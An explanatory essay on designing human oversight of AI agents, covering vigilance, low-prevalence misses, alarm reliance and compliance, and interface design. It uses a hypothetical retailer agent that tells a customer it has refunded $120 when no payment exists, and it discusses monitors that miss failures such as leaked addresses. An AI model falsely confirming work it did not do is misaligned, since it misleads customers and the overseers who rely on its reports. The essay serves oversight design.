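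Many overseers never learn whether a case they passed was sound, so experiments with constant feedback may overstate how strict their criterion for flagging a failure becomes. But people can also learn that failures are rare without getting feedback. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses experiments in which participants got no feedback during the main task but were told before each block how many images would show cancerous cells. They still missed a larger proportion of those images when there were few of them. A dashboard that shows a 99.9% success rate might well have the same effect on overseers.

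### Complacency with reliable automation

In the experiments described so far, people searched without an automated system, whereas an overseer watches a system that is usually right, often while doing something else. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied this situation in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), with 40 people across two experiments. In the first, participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They had to catch any malfunction the system missed. The system caught a constant share of malfunctions for half of the participants and a varying share for the other half.

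After about 20 minutes, the people with constantly reliable automation were substantially worse at catching its failures. In the second experiment, people only had to monitor the gauges, and they did so efficiently. The problem therefore came from combining steady reliability with other work that needed attention. Someone who answers email while a coding agent runs is in roughly the same position.

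A company wouldn't periodically make its agent less reliable to keep users alert, but it could seed failures so that the overseer sees them more often. The experiment doesn't show that seeding would work as well as real variation in reliability, and the failures in it were frequent rather than rare.

### What the remedies cost

Many obvious remedies for missing rare targets have failed. Wolfe's group tried seven in 2007, including slowing responses and having two people search together, and Peltier and Becker report that only one raised detection. Other researchers used eye trackers to tell searchers which parts of the display they had not yet looked at, but Becker and colleagues report that this neither made the search more thorough nor reduced the low-prevalence effect. This result is discouraging for interfaces that would mark the unread steps of a trace.

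The only method that worked in 2007 was interrupting the search with short bursts in which targets were common. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes the design. People searched 1,000 simulated X-ray images for weapons at 2% prevalence without feedback, interspersed with ten bursts of 40 images at 50% prevalence with feedback. They then missed no more of the rare weapons than of the common ones. But false alarms also rose and d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts had shifted the criterion for reporting a weapon. Two later studies, with cervical-cancer screeners and airport screeners, did find a gain in d′ as well. The bursts added 400 images to a workload of 1,000, and their benefit fades within a few dozen trials.

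False feedback has a similar effect. When Schwark and colleagues falsely told people they had missed a target in 20% of the images they had correctly passed, both hits and false alarms increased. Using this method in a workplace would also require the employer to deceive staff.

**Probe trials.** Becker and colleagues tested whether scattering probes, which are displays known to contain a target, through a search helps people find rare targets. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls in 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which contained a T. In one version, the researchers mixed in 50 probes and showed people where the T was after they responded. People then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, while false alarms stayed below 2.2% and did not measurably change. Scattered probes worked about as well as a block of frequent targets. A later experiment suggested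 that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone.

The researchers took the steady false-alarm rate as evidence that discrimination had improved. Their eye-tracking experiment gives this some support, since probes raised the hit rate from 68% to 76%, mainly by getting people to look at the target more often. But false alarms were so rare that a modest rise could easily have been missed. In the equal-width model, a looser criterion that raised hits by the same amount would raise a 1% false-alarm rate to only about 1.8%. For the retailer, that would mean about 80 more false alarms a day and less than one extra failure caught.

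Probes also improve detection only of the kinds of target they contain. In the second experiment, people searched for both T and O. When every probe was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os.

Breast screening programmes in Australia have two radiologists read each mammogram. Chen and Howe tested whether one reader could do better than two if the time saved went to reading extra images that always contained a target. They told participants about these catch trials, which raised the apparent prevalence of targets from 4% to 44%. The comparison was small, with seven pairs of students in the two-reader condition.

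When the target was a letter T, the catch trials appeared to raise hits, and there was weak evidence that d′ improved. With fuzzy discs that looked more like tumours, hits probably rose again, but the false-alarm rate nearly tripled to about 20% and d′ did not improve. At the retailer, that rate would produce about 2,000 needless flags a day. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Their result suggests that seeding helps most when failures are easy to recognise once someone looks, and least when sound cases resemble failures.

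**Choosing the most suspicious item.** Becker and colleagues also describe an experiment by Taylor's group that eliminated the low-prevalence effect by asking people to pick the item that most resembled a target, instead of saying whether a target was present. This method produces something like a false alarm on every display without a target. The effect returned when other researchers also asked whether the chosen item really was a target. An oversight team might avoid this by checking each pick against an independent record, such as the retailer's payment database, but these experiments didn't test that.

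*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when all targets earned the same reward. When reward and prevalence favoured different targets, though, prevalence had the stronger influence. By the cost formula in the previous section, paying more for hits should also produce more false alarms, unless the employer charges for those too.

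**Breaks.** In Mackworth's studies, a half-hour break or even a telephone call reduced or removed the decline, whereas urging people to pay attention had no effect. Klein and Feltmate describe another experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. People in that study made the fewest false reports at the same times as they were best at detecting targets, which suggests that greater alertness doesn't have to mean more false alarms. Breaks are easy to arrange and should be the first thing to try for live monitoring. But a rested overseer still expects almost every case to be sound, so there is little reason to think that breaks eliminate the low-prevalence effect.

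Many countries require airports to test screeners on the job with software that projects a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly scores fall below a standard must take remedial training. Becker and colleagues say that the main uses so far are training and monitoring, so any direct benefit for finding real threats is possible but not established. According to a guide from CREST, a British research centre on security threats, projected images may not look real enough to make threats seem more common.

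Every projected image shows a threat, so the images measure hits but not false alarms. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) explains that rejecting a harmless bag usually leads only to a hand search. Screeners could therefore raise their test scores just by rejecting more bags.

### Seeding the feedback, not the work

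Epping and colleagues ran an experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants judged whether white blood cells were blasts, a cancerous type. They received feedback on a third of the images, which had known answers, and the rest represented the real work. Blasts made up 20% of the real work for every group, and either 20% or 50% of the feedback images, depending on the group. Half of the groups answered yes or no, and the other half used a slider to give a probability.

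With 20% blasts in the feedback, individuals missed roughly 35–40% of the blasts in the real work and wrongly flagged 10–15% of the other cells. Balanced feedback lowered the misses and raised the false alarms, bringing the two error rates much closer together. The real work was the same in both cases, so the change in errors came from the feedback alone.

The slider helped once the researchers combined several people's answers. When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, the majority of nine yes-or-no judgements per image still missed 28% of blasts. Averaging the slider probabilities did much better, because it kept doubts such as "40% likely" that a yes-or-no answer could not express.

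The researchers then corrected the probabilities against the images with known answers. They fitted two numbers, α and β, in the formula

ln[f / (1 − f)] = α × ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

where p is the stated probability and f the corrected one. Correcting each person separately backfired, and individual misses rose to nearly 60%. Even after averaging, about three-quarters of the images that the crowd rated between 29% and 43% likely to be blasts really were blasts. A second correction, fitted to the crowd's averages, moved these ratings up. Misses fell to about 9%, with false alarms of only about 3%.

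This is the most promising result among the remedies, but the experiment's prevalence of 20% is 200 times the retailer's. A false-alarm rate of 3% would still give the retailer about 300 needless flags a day. The method also required nine judgements per image and a supply of cases with known answers.

Without such a correction, adding reviewers can make detection worse. In the earlier experiments that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, individuals missed 51% of blasts at 10% prevalence, and majority votes missed even more. For example, if three reviewers each independently catch 40% of failures, a majority vote catches only 35%. Flagging every case that at least one reviewer flags would catch 78%, but if each reviewer has a false-alarm rate of 5%, the group's rate rises to 14%.

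### From X-ray images to agent traces

The criterion shift is the finding most likely to carry over to AI oversight. It appears in both students and professionals, in tasks with tones, letters, luggage and cells, and the formula for the best criterion also predicts it. An overseer who has approved thousands of valid refunds will probably need stronger evidence to question the next one.

The vigilance decrement transfers to fewer settings. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that vigilance experiments use fleeting signals, whereas a screening image stays until the reader moves on. Klein and Feltmate summarise Donald Broadbent's 1971 review of the field, which found no decline in detection when signals stayed in view. The clock test is therefore a reasonable model of someone watching an agent's actions scroll past, but a poor one of someone reading yesterday's log.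 The log reader may well get tired too, but we can't predict how quickly from Mackworth's curve.

Reading a trace also differs from searching for a gun. In standard search experiments, each trial lasts about two seconds, according to Paavola and Moore (2025) in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, and airport screeners often take only about six seconds per image. A trace can take many minutes to read, and the failure may be spread across several steps. In the refund example, the overseer has to notice that one step contains a confident message about a payment that doesn't appear in the others. Overseers might stop early by reading the summary and skipping the tool results, but an eye-tracking study of letters on a screen can't establish that. Security analysts who investigate network alerts have a more similar task. *Mapping between cognitive theories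 and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes them as working for long periods through large numbers of alerts, most of them false.

The biggest difference between laboratory searchers and overseers is that the searchers know what they are looking for. Even two possible targets make a search harder. Donnelly and colleagues describe experiments in which people looking for two colours wasted time on objects of neither colour. An overseer has to look for any number of failures, including some that nobody has seen before. Probes did not help searchers find the letter they left out, so seeded refund errors may not help overseers notice a privacy leak. A good score on seeded failures is evidence only about similar failures.

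Seeding failures is a useful way to measure reviewers' ability. Peltier and Becker tested 141 students and found that accuracy at 50% prevalence correlated at 0.67 with accuracy at 10%. A short test with many seeded failures could therefore identify the better reviewers, but it would not measure how often they miss failures on the job.

Seeding only the flagged actions requires fewer seeded cases and less money for bonuses. To raise the apparent prevalence to 10%, the retailer would have to add about 1,100 seeded failures to its 10,000 daily actions, but only about 46 to the 508 actions that the monitor flags.

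## Experiments on alerts and false alarms

With a monitor, the retailer's overseer no longer has to search 10,000 actions a day for ten failures, and mainly decides whether to act on each of the 508 alerts and whether to leave everything else alone. The researcher Joachim Meyer called these two behaviours compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting when an alert sounds, such as opening the refund case to check it, and reliance means holding back while the monitor is silent, such as answering email until the next alert.

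In theory, compliance should depend on how many alerts are real, so false alarms should weaken it. Reliance should depend on how many of the cases without alerts are sound, so misses should weaken it. If so, a monitor with many false alarms would slow people's responses to alerts but still leave them free to do other work between alerts.

### False alarms also damage reliance

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested 32 students who used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while monitoring a hard-to-read gauge for failures. The gauge failed, leaving its safe range, in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students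 knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

Misses weakened only students' reliance on the alarm's silence. Students with the miss-prone alarm steered worse than those with the perfect alarm, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge, but they responded to true alarms just as quickly, in about 0.4 seconds. Students with the false-alarm-prone system took 1.69 seconds to respond to true alarms, longer than the 0.91 seconds that people with no alarm needed to notice a failure. Their sensitivity (d′) to gauge failures was also lower, at 2.04 compared with 3.03 for people with no alarm.

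That system never missed a failure, so its users could have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent. Even then, they steered worse than the group with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they were still checking the gauge. Dixon and colleagues offer several possible reasons. False alarms are easy to notice, so people may come to distrust the whole system, even when it is silent. The frequent interruptions may also have disrupted their steering.

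In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tried to make both kinds of error equally noticeable. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, with a red or green cue before each image and feedback after each answer. The accuracy of the green cues did not measurably affect compliance with the red ones. But when only 75% of red cues were right, the students ignored the green cues, although 90% of those were right. Similarly, the retailer's 499 false alerts a day could lead an overseer to start rereading unflagged actions, of which only about one in 9,500 is a failure.

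However, false alarms aren't always the worse error. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, had student pilots do a tracking task while watching for air traffic conflicts. The pilots did better with an alert that produced four false alarms for every miss than with one that produced equal numbers. Dixon's false-alarm-prone system was also extreme, sounding in 72 of 80 trials.

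### The cry-wolf effect

People who have experienced many false alarms respond slowly to later alarms or ignore them, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments on this effect with 256 people. In the first, 56 students ordered chemicals for a simulated plant while an alarm flagged containers of faulty product. They couldn't inspect the containers, and they lost as many points for a needless repair as for a missed fault. The alarm's ability to distinguish faulty containers from good ones (d′) was the same for everyone, but the researchers varied the prevalence of faults so that the share of alarms that were real ranged from 10% to 90% across groups.

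By the second half of the experiment, students acted on about 16% of alarms when 10% were real, and on almost all of them when at least 70% were. The averages looked like probability matching, in which people act on roughly the share of alarms they believe to be real. But individual students differed widely. Among the 35 students for whom half or fewer of the alarms were real, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 acted on some and not others, and three acted on nearly all.

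Probability matching is a poor strategy when people can't tell real alarms from false ones. If 30% of alarms are real, someone who acts on a random 30% of them makes the right decision 58% of the time, while someone who ignores them all is right 70% of the time and has more attention left for other work. So the students who ignored nearly every alarm were mostly behaving rationally, given how the experiment paid them.

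The retailer's costs are different. If a needless check costs $2 and a missed refund costs $700, an alert is worth checking as long as more than about 0.3% of such alerts are real. At the retailer, 1.8% are real, so the overseer should check every one. But this is unlikely from people who act on only 16% of alarms when 10% are real.

### The 70% break-even

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated how reliable an alerting aid must be before people perform better with it than without it. They scored 35 comparisons from earlier experiments by whether the aid significantly helped or harmed performance, then fitted a line relating these scores to the aid's reliability, the share of all cases it classified correctly. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 70% reliability, with an uncertainty range of 63% to 77%.

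Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They measured the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance, which depends heavily on how much data a study collected. They also dropped studies without a suitable comparison and added three others. The break-even came out at 65%, but the margin now ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of their 12 studies found any harm from the aid, and without those two there would have been no break-even. Both came from the same research group, and one was Dixon's joystick experiment.

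So the 70% figure is a loose summary of some laboratory tasks and a poor design target. Reliability is also the wrong measure when failures are rare, because even a monitor that never alerts would score above 70%. Rein and colleagues had this problem with software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. Its reliability was above their 65% threshold if they counted all the aircraft pairs it had correctly not flagged, and below it if they counted none. They tried predictive value instead, but found no reliable relationship between it and how much an aid helped.

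*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a dissertation that pools 22 studies of people doing two tasks at once, reports a similar number. People mostly followed alerts without checking when more than about 70% were real, and mostly checked them when fewer were. The switch for silence came near 60%. These thresholds don't show which behavior helps people, and the data on how often people checked alerts came from only three articles. Wickens and Colcombe point out that people may also keep depending on an aid that makes them perform worse.

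### One threshold or several

An ordinary alarm has two states, on and off. In 1988, Robert Sorkin and colleagues proposed likelihood alerts, which have several levels that show how likely a real problem is. Their test had only six participants, and the extra levels helped only when the participants' other task was difficult.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk ran a larger comparison with 44 students in the simulated chemical plant (*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*). Of 100 containers, 30 were faulty, and each of the three systems tested flagged 68. The first system showed a red alarm for all 68 (43% right). The second showed a red alarm for 16 (88% right) and a yellow warning for the other 52. The third split those warnings into 18 amber ones (50% right) and 34 yellow ones (18% right).

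The last two columns below combine the students' average responses with the predictive value of each level.

| System | Alerts acted on | Faulty containers repaired | Needless repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red only | 38 of 68 | about 16 | about 22 |
| Red and yellow | 28 of 68 | about 18 | about 10 |
| Red, amber and yellow | 29 of 68 | about 20 | about 9 |

The graded systems reduced needless repairs. They may also have reduced misses, but that difference was not statistically reliable. Students acted on every red alarm but on only one of the 34 yellow warnings in the third system. In effect, they treated yellow as green, so Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that a single alarm with a stricter threshold would have worked just as well. When the Berlin laboratory later ran that comparison with 60 students, the strict single alarm led to the fewest misses. The alarm itself missed more faults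 than the graded systems did, but students acted on it often enough to make up the difference.

This doesn't mean that the retailer should simply tighten its threshold. In the earlier calculation, a stricter threshold left six alerts a day, three of them real. With a graded system, those six could be red and the other 502 yellow, and the yellow alerts would include six more failures. Only 1.2% of the yellow alerts would be real, but because a missed refund costs $700, each would still be worth a $2 check. If overseers treated yellow as green, they would lose two-thirds of the failures the monitor had caught. A graded design therefore needs someone whose job includes checking the yellow alerts, or at least a random sample of them.

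### Showing the evidence

In the later experiments by Manzey and colleagues, people could check an alarm against the underlying data before acting, though checking took time away from their other task. With this option, they ignored far fewer alarms, even when the researchers made checking more laborious. They ignored more alarms again when they were given a further task. Giving overseers the evidence therefore counteracts the cry-wolf effect as long as they have time to look at it.

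Extra evidence and likelihood levels partly substitute for each other. Bustamante (2005), in *A signal detection analysis*, found that both helped people tell true alarms from false ones. But the extra evidence helped only people with a simple on-off alarm, whereas likelihood levels helped whether or not people had the extra evidence, especially under a high workload. If the retailer could add only one of these for a busy team, this finding would favour likelihood levels.

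Checking evidence takes time, even when it helps. Wiczorek and Manzey note in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* that people who distrust an alarm may check every instance of it, which hurts productivity. The retailer wants every alarm checked if a check takes a minute, but not if it takes an hour. In these experiments, a check usually showed whether the alarm was real, but checking an agent's trace often won't, particularly if the overseer sees only the agent's own confident message. In the refund case, the useful evidence is the payment record, which the agent didn't write.

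### Whether the person or the AI judges first

An interface can show the monitor's verdict before the overseer has formed a view, or it can have the overseer commit to a judgement first. In Wiczorek and colleagues' blurred-digit experiment, the cue came two seconds before the image, and people with the cue did worse than the cue would have done alone. In the final block, their d′ was 1.46 with the weaker cues and 2.39 with the better ones, while obeying every cue would have given 1.93 and 3.03. So people don't necessarily defer to a machine's verdict when they see it first.

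They can also defer too much. When Friedman and colleagues tested a computerised diagnostic system, clinicians abandoned their own correct decisions for its wrong advice in 6% of cases, so forming a view first evidently didn't protect them completely. The two experiments show that designers have to guard against both too much deference and too little, but neither compared the two orders directly, so they don't establish which is better.

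Rare failures limit the options for when to show alerts, because nobody can judge 10,000 actions before seeing the alerts, and an overseer working through a queue of alerts already knows that each case was flagged. The retailer could still hide the monitor's score and reasons until the overseer has looked at the records and entered a provisional answer. It could also mix in a few unflagged cases, so that overseers can't assume every case in the queue was flagged. These steps would take extra time, but recording the overseer's answers before and after seeing the score and reasons would let the retailer count how often people abandon a correct answer and how often they fix a wrong one.

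### Grouping and timing

The plant and joystick experiments presented alerts one at a time and gave people 5 to 25 seconds to respond. They offer little guidance on whether to group or delay alerts, so the case for either rests mainly on reasoning.

Suppose a new discount code triggers alerts on 200 valid refunds. If the interface groups these alerts, the overseer can find the cause once instead of 200 times. But one click could then dismiss a real failure that shares the code. A safer interface would show what the grouped refunds have in common and list any that differ, such as a refund with no matching payment. Grouping alerts by conversation also makes sense, because an agent's errors tend to cluster within conversations.

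Whether an alert should interrupt the overseer depends on what could happen while it waits. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends stronger real-time controls where an agent's actions are high-stakes or hard to reverse, such as deleting records or transferring money. An alert about a missing refund can usually wait until the overseer finishes the current case. Because a deletion can't wait, the monitor should halt the agent before alerting the overseer, who can then decide without time pressure. If every alert interrupts immediately, the overseer may do worse on the other task even between alarms, as Dixon's students may have done.

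### One alert from detection to decision

Suppose the retailer's agent tells a customer that it has refunded $120. The monitor compares the message with the payment system, finds no matching payment and puts an alert in the overseer's queue. The overseer needs enough information to decide whether the refund is really missing and what to do.

| Item | In the refund alert | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| What deviated | A confirmed refund has no matching payment | Recommended |
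| Evidence | The message, the order and the payment record, side by side | Tested |
| Confidence | About one in 56 alerts like this is real | Tested |
| Consequence | The customer is owed $120 | Recommended |
| Time left | Today's payment run closes at 6 p.m. | Recommended |
| Available actions | Reissue, dismiss, or send to the payments team | Recommended |

The recommended items are mostly common sense, and the experiments had little reason to test them. A laboratory alarm usually concerns one kind of fault with one correct response, so nobody needs an explanation of what went wrong or a choice of remedies. Both matter more in industry. Human Reliability Associates' *The Psychology Behind Alarm Response* describes EEMUA 191, an engineering guide to alarm systems, which covers how to present an alarm and how to help the operator reach the controls needed to respond. For AI agents, Partnership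 on AI bases the amount of monitoring an action needs on its stakes and reversibility, and it makes sense to show the same facts to the person handling the alert.

Researchers have done more testing on how to express confidence. In the studies that Schuler reviews, people used a combat identification aid more appropriately when they knew its predictive value. In another experiment, telling people an aid's hit rate did not improve their performance. This is understandable, since a 90% hit rate sounds reassuring but leaves the overseer to work out that only 1.8% of alerts are real, and few people can do that calculation. When Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave 48 physicians the relevant figures as probabilities, the physicians found the right predictive value in 10% of cases. With counts of patients instead, they found it in 46%. The refund alert therefore gives the figure as one in 56.

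The overseer then opens the payment record. If the refund went through under another order number, the overseer dismisses the alert and records why. If there is no payment, the overseer reissues the refund and follows the case until the new payment appears. Both outcomes should be used to update the figure of one in 56, which otherwise becomes outdated as soon as the agent or the monitor changes.

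### When silence misleads

A monitor that compares refund messages with payments will not raise an alert if the agent starts sending one customer's address to another. The monitor is working as designed, and its measured hit rate is still 90%, because the test set contained no privacy leaks. The overseer may take the lack of alerts about addresses as evidence that there is no problem.

People readily accept a monitor's silence when it has usually been right. In the first plant experiment, when at least 80% of green lights were correct, every student let at least 90% of them pass. The retailer's monitor raises no alarm for one failure for every 9,491 sound actions, so its silence is right 99.99% of the time, at least for the failures it can detect. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, count an operator's failure to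 react among the signs of over-reliance. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish the danger of an aid giving no advice from the danger of it giving wrong advice when it first fails after working well.

People can compensate for misses they know about. In Dixon's experiment, students with the miss-prone alarm caught 95% of the failures it missed. In a study by Gérard and Manzey that Schuler describes, reducing the share of silences that were correct from 98% to 93% lowered reliance by about a quarter. Compliance fell as much only when the share of alarms that were correct was reduced from 90% to 70%. But Dixon's students knew that their alarm missed failures, had the gauge in front of them and were looking for one known fault that occurred in half of the trials. An overseer who never hears about the leaked addresses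 has no reason to rely less on the monitor.

The interface can at least avoid implying that a conversation with no alert has no failures. Instead of a green light, it could show which checks ran on that conversation, such as "payment matched", and which didn't, such as "privacy not checked". A monitor that has crashed should look different from one that has found nothing. These recommendations haven't been tested directly, and overseers may well learn to ignore the list. The list also can't include a check for a failure that nobody has thought of, so the retailer still needs people to read a random sample of the conversations that raised no alert.

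## Experiments on displaying what a system is doing

Nobody had built a check for the leaked addresses, so no alert could flag them. An overseer might still catch such a failure if the interface showed the agent's work in a way that made problems easy to see. Designers of industrial control rooms have worked on this problem for decades, because their operators can't directly see the heat and pressure they manage and sometimes face faults that no procedure covers.

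### Drawing the rules a sound system obeys

Ecological interface design is the best-known attempt to solve this problem. In *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1990) start with a flaw in ordinary control panels, which give each sensor its own dial. They imagine someone tying a shoe by typing commands to two robot arms, guided only by 15 meters that show the coordinates of the laces, the arms and the shoe. The meters cover every position, but it would be very hard to tell from them that a lace had snapped.

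The operator of such a panel has to infer what matters from quantities that are easy to measure. Vicente and Rasmussen want displays that show what matters directly, as a planimeter does for area. The user traces a planimeter around the outline of a shape and reads off the area, whereas finding the area with a ruler takes a formula and some arithmetic.

The designer begins by modelling the system at several levels, from its purposes at the top to its components at the bottom. Each level explains why the one below it exists and how the system achieves the one above. The model includes the system's purposes, the physical laws it can't break and the limits of its construction, such as the number of pumps. The designer then turns these constraints into shapes on the screen, so that operators can see a violation as a mismatch in the picture. Operators also control the system through the picture,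 for example by dragging a valve's marker to a new setting.

The model contains no list of faults because a list would include only those that somebody had foreseen. An unforeseen fault can still break a known constraint.

### A leak in a heated reservoir

The standard example is DURESS, a simulated plant with two reservoirs of water. The operator has to keep one at 40 °C and the other at 20 °C, while supplying enough water from each to meet a changing demand. There are two pumps, six valves and two heaters, and the effect of any adjustment appears only after a delay. Two equations describe each reservoir:

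rate of change of volume = (mass flowing in − mass flowing out) / density

temperature = energy / (volume × density × specific heat capacity)

The ecological display draws the first equation as a funnel. A bar at the top shows the inflow, a bar at the bottom shows the outflow, and a line joins their ends. If the bottom bar is wider, the line slants and the volume should be falling, at a rate given by the slope. If the bars are equal, the line is vertical and the volume should hold steady. A similar funnel shows the energy balance. Between the two funnels, a diagonal line shows the temperature that corresponds to a given energy, and its slope depends on the volume.

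Suppose ten litres of water a second flow into the warmer reservoir and ten flow out through the outlet. Then a crack opens and leaks another half litre a second. The temperature stays at 40 °C, because the escaping water carries its share of the heat away, and the outlet still meets the demand. Both of the operator's goals look met, so the failure is hidden, at least until the reservoir runs dry and the heater damages it. On the funnel, the line is vertical, but the level next to it is falling by 30 litres a minute. The operator can see that the reservoir is losing water even though the plant has no leak detector.

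A conventional diagram of the plant also shows the level falling, but it shows the valve settings and not the flows, so the operator has to estimate whether those settings should make the level fall. A blocked valve is also easier to find on the ecological display, which shows a setting of "open" next to a flow of zero.

The shapes also help with diagnosis. If the temperature changes unexpectedly, the operator can check the slope of the diagonal line. A changed slope points to the water balance, and an unchanged slope points to the energy balance. The operator can then check whether an input or the output changed and, if it was an input, whether the change came from the heater or the incoming water.

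Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledge that operators have to trust the designer, because the display shows only the quantities the designer chose. For example, if a shoelace breaks, its tension suddenly matters, but none of the 15 meters shows tension. They argue that the laws of physics limit this problem, since mass and energy balance even in situations nobody anticipated, and this is convincing for tanks of water.

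### Comparisons with conventional displays

*Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* describes a six-month experiment on a later version of the same simulated plant. Participants used either an ecological display or a conventional diagram to start up, adjust and shut down the plant, and to deal with routine and unusual faults. Those with the ecological display detected faults faster and diagnosed them more accurately, although individuals differed widely. The experiment was long enough for the novelty of a new display to wear off, but the simulated plant had only two tanks and was much simpler than a power station.

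*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) reports a more realistic test, with six licensed crews on a full simulator of a nuclear plant. The test compared traditional, advanced and ecological displays of the plant's turbine side. The traditional display was a computer version of the original wall panels. The advanced display kept the same plant diagrams but added small trend graphs and other graphics that process experts considered useful.

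Each crew worked through six scenarios, three with faults that the procedures covered and three with faults that the procedures couldn't resolve. The researchers scored the period before the first alarm separately from the 30 to 40 minutes after it. An expert watched each crew and awarded points for actions, such as a timely response, that other specialists had defined in advance. The researchers then adjusted the scores for workload.

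The ecological display had a marked advantage only when crews were monitoring before any alarm had sounded and the procedures did not cover the fault. Of the four situations, this is the closest to watching for a hidden failure. The choice of display made little difference when the procedures covered the fault. It also made little difference after the alarm, although the theory predicted that the ecological display would help crews deal with unfamiliar faults as well as notice them. Averaged over all four situations, there was no reliable difference between the displays (p = 0.41).

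An effect in one situation out of four, with each average based on only six scores (one per crew), could easily be a fluke, although the statistical test for the pattern was significant (p = 0.02). The expert also presumably knew which display each crew was using. On the other hand, the crews already knew something like the traditional panels, because they came from a plant of the same design, and they had only about seven hours of training for the experiment. That should have put the ecological display at a disadvantage. The result is encouraging, but it needs a larger replication.

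The best display for noticing a fault can also differ from the best one for explaining it. In an experiment by the engineer Catherine Burns, people detected sensor failures fastest with a display that did little to integrate related readings. They diagnosed the failures fastest and most accurately with the most integrated display, which contained no more data than the others. A team might therefore want a simple display for detecting faults and a more integrated one for diagnosing them.

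An ecological display also depends on its sensors. If a flow meter is wrong, the funnel can show a leak that doesn't exist. In a comparison of displays with full and minimal sets of sensors, people diagnosed failures best when they had both the ecological display and the full set.

People in all of these experiments were mostly running a plant themselves, but an air traffic simulation came closer to AI oversight. Sixteen students and staff at Delft University of Technology supervised software that occasionally proposed a new course for an aircraft. If they did not accept or reject a proposal within 30 seconds, the software carried it out. An ecological display showed which headings and speeds would bring the aircraft too close to others. The display relied on positions that the aircraft broadcast, so a dangerous course could look safe when those positions were wrong.

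In one version, clicking on a danger zone highlighted the aircraft that caused it, so participants could compare the zone with the aircraft's position on radar. This helped them detect and diagnose faulty data when traffic was complex. It also seemed to make them more eager to take over from the software, whether or not the data were faulty. Counting only interventions would therefore have overstated how well the highlighting helped people tell good advice from bad.

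### Situation awareness and extra data

Mica Endsley's model of situation awareness is a common way to describe what a display should give its user. Its three levels are perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. In the refund example, the overseer perceives a confirmation message but no payment, understands that the customer is still owed $120, and projects that the refund will miss today's payment run. A panel of separate dials mainly supports perception, while the funnel supports understanding and its slope helps with projection.

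Researchers often measure situation awareness by freezing a simulation and asking participants about its current state. In the nuclear experiment, Burns, Jamieson and colleagues found that the ecological display improved situation awareness in scenarios where operators couldn't rely on procedures, but not where procedures were available. This matches the performance scores, but both results come from the same crews, so neither independently confirms the other.

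*Designing for Situation Awareness* criticises much of this research for analysing the situation quickly, if not shallowly, and then asking operators questions based on that analysis. Its own approach puts most of the effort into understanding the situation. The criticism is especially relevant to hidden failures, because whoever writes the questions has to know what the failure is, and asking "Was the refund paid?" would prompt the participant to check. An overseer could do well on every question the experimenter thought to ask and still be unaware of the failure that matters.

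Extra data doesn't reliably improve awareness. Only a small part of what a control room displays is relevant at any moment, and operators have to find it. The engineer David Woods called this the significance-of-data problem. In the nuclear experiment, the ecological display supported monitoring for unexpected faults better than the added trend graphs did, but this doesn't show that the graphs did harm. In *Beyond Accuracy*, extra trace detail did do harm, but the overseers were language models. There is good evidence that human overseers can do worse when they are also shown the AI's own assessment.

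### When the display includes the AI's opinion

Woods later worked with Morey and Rayo on an experiment that *npj Digital Medicine* published in 2025. They describe it in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The experiment had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each review ten past intensive-care cases and rate their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for emergencies and low concern for other patients.

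The display had four versions. One had no AI assistance. Another added the AI's estimate, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention. A third had AI annotations that highlighted relevant readings among the patient's vital signs, and the last had both.

Participants did 53% to 67% better with the AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. These percentages are relative to how well people separated emergencies from other cases on their own, so a fall of 100% means that their ratings no longer separated the two. For example, if unaided participants rated emergencies three points higher on average than patients who were fine, after a fall of 120% they would rate emergencies 0.6 points lower.

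Nurses easily handled some of the cases that the AI got wrong when they worked without it. The misleading percentage apparently changed how they interpreted the evidence. According to AI Frontiers, follow-up analyses suggested that participants couldn't reliably tell when the AI's predictions were wrong, and that they had not become lazy or deliberately left the decision to it.

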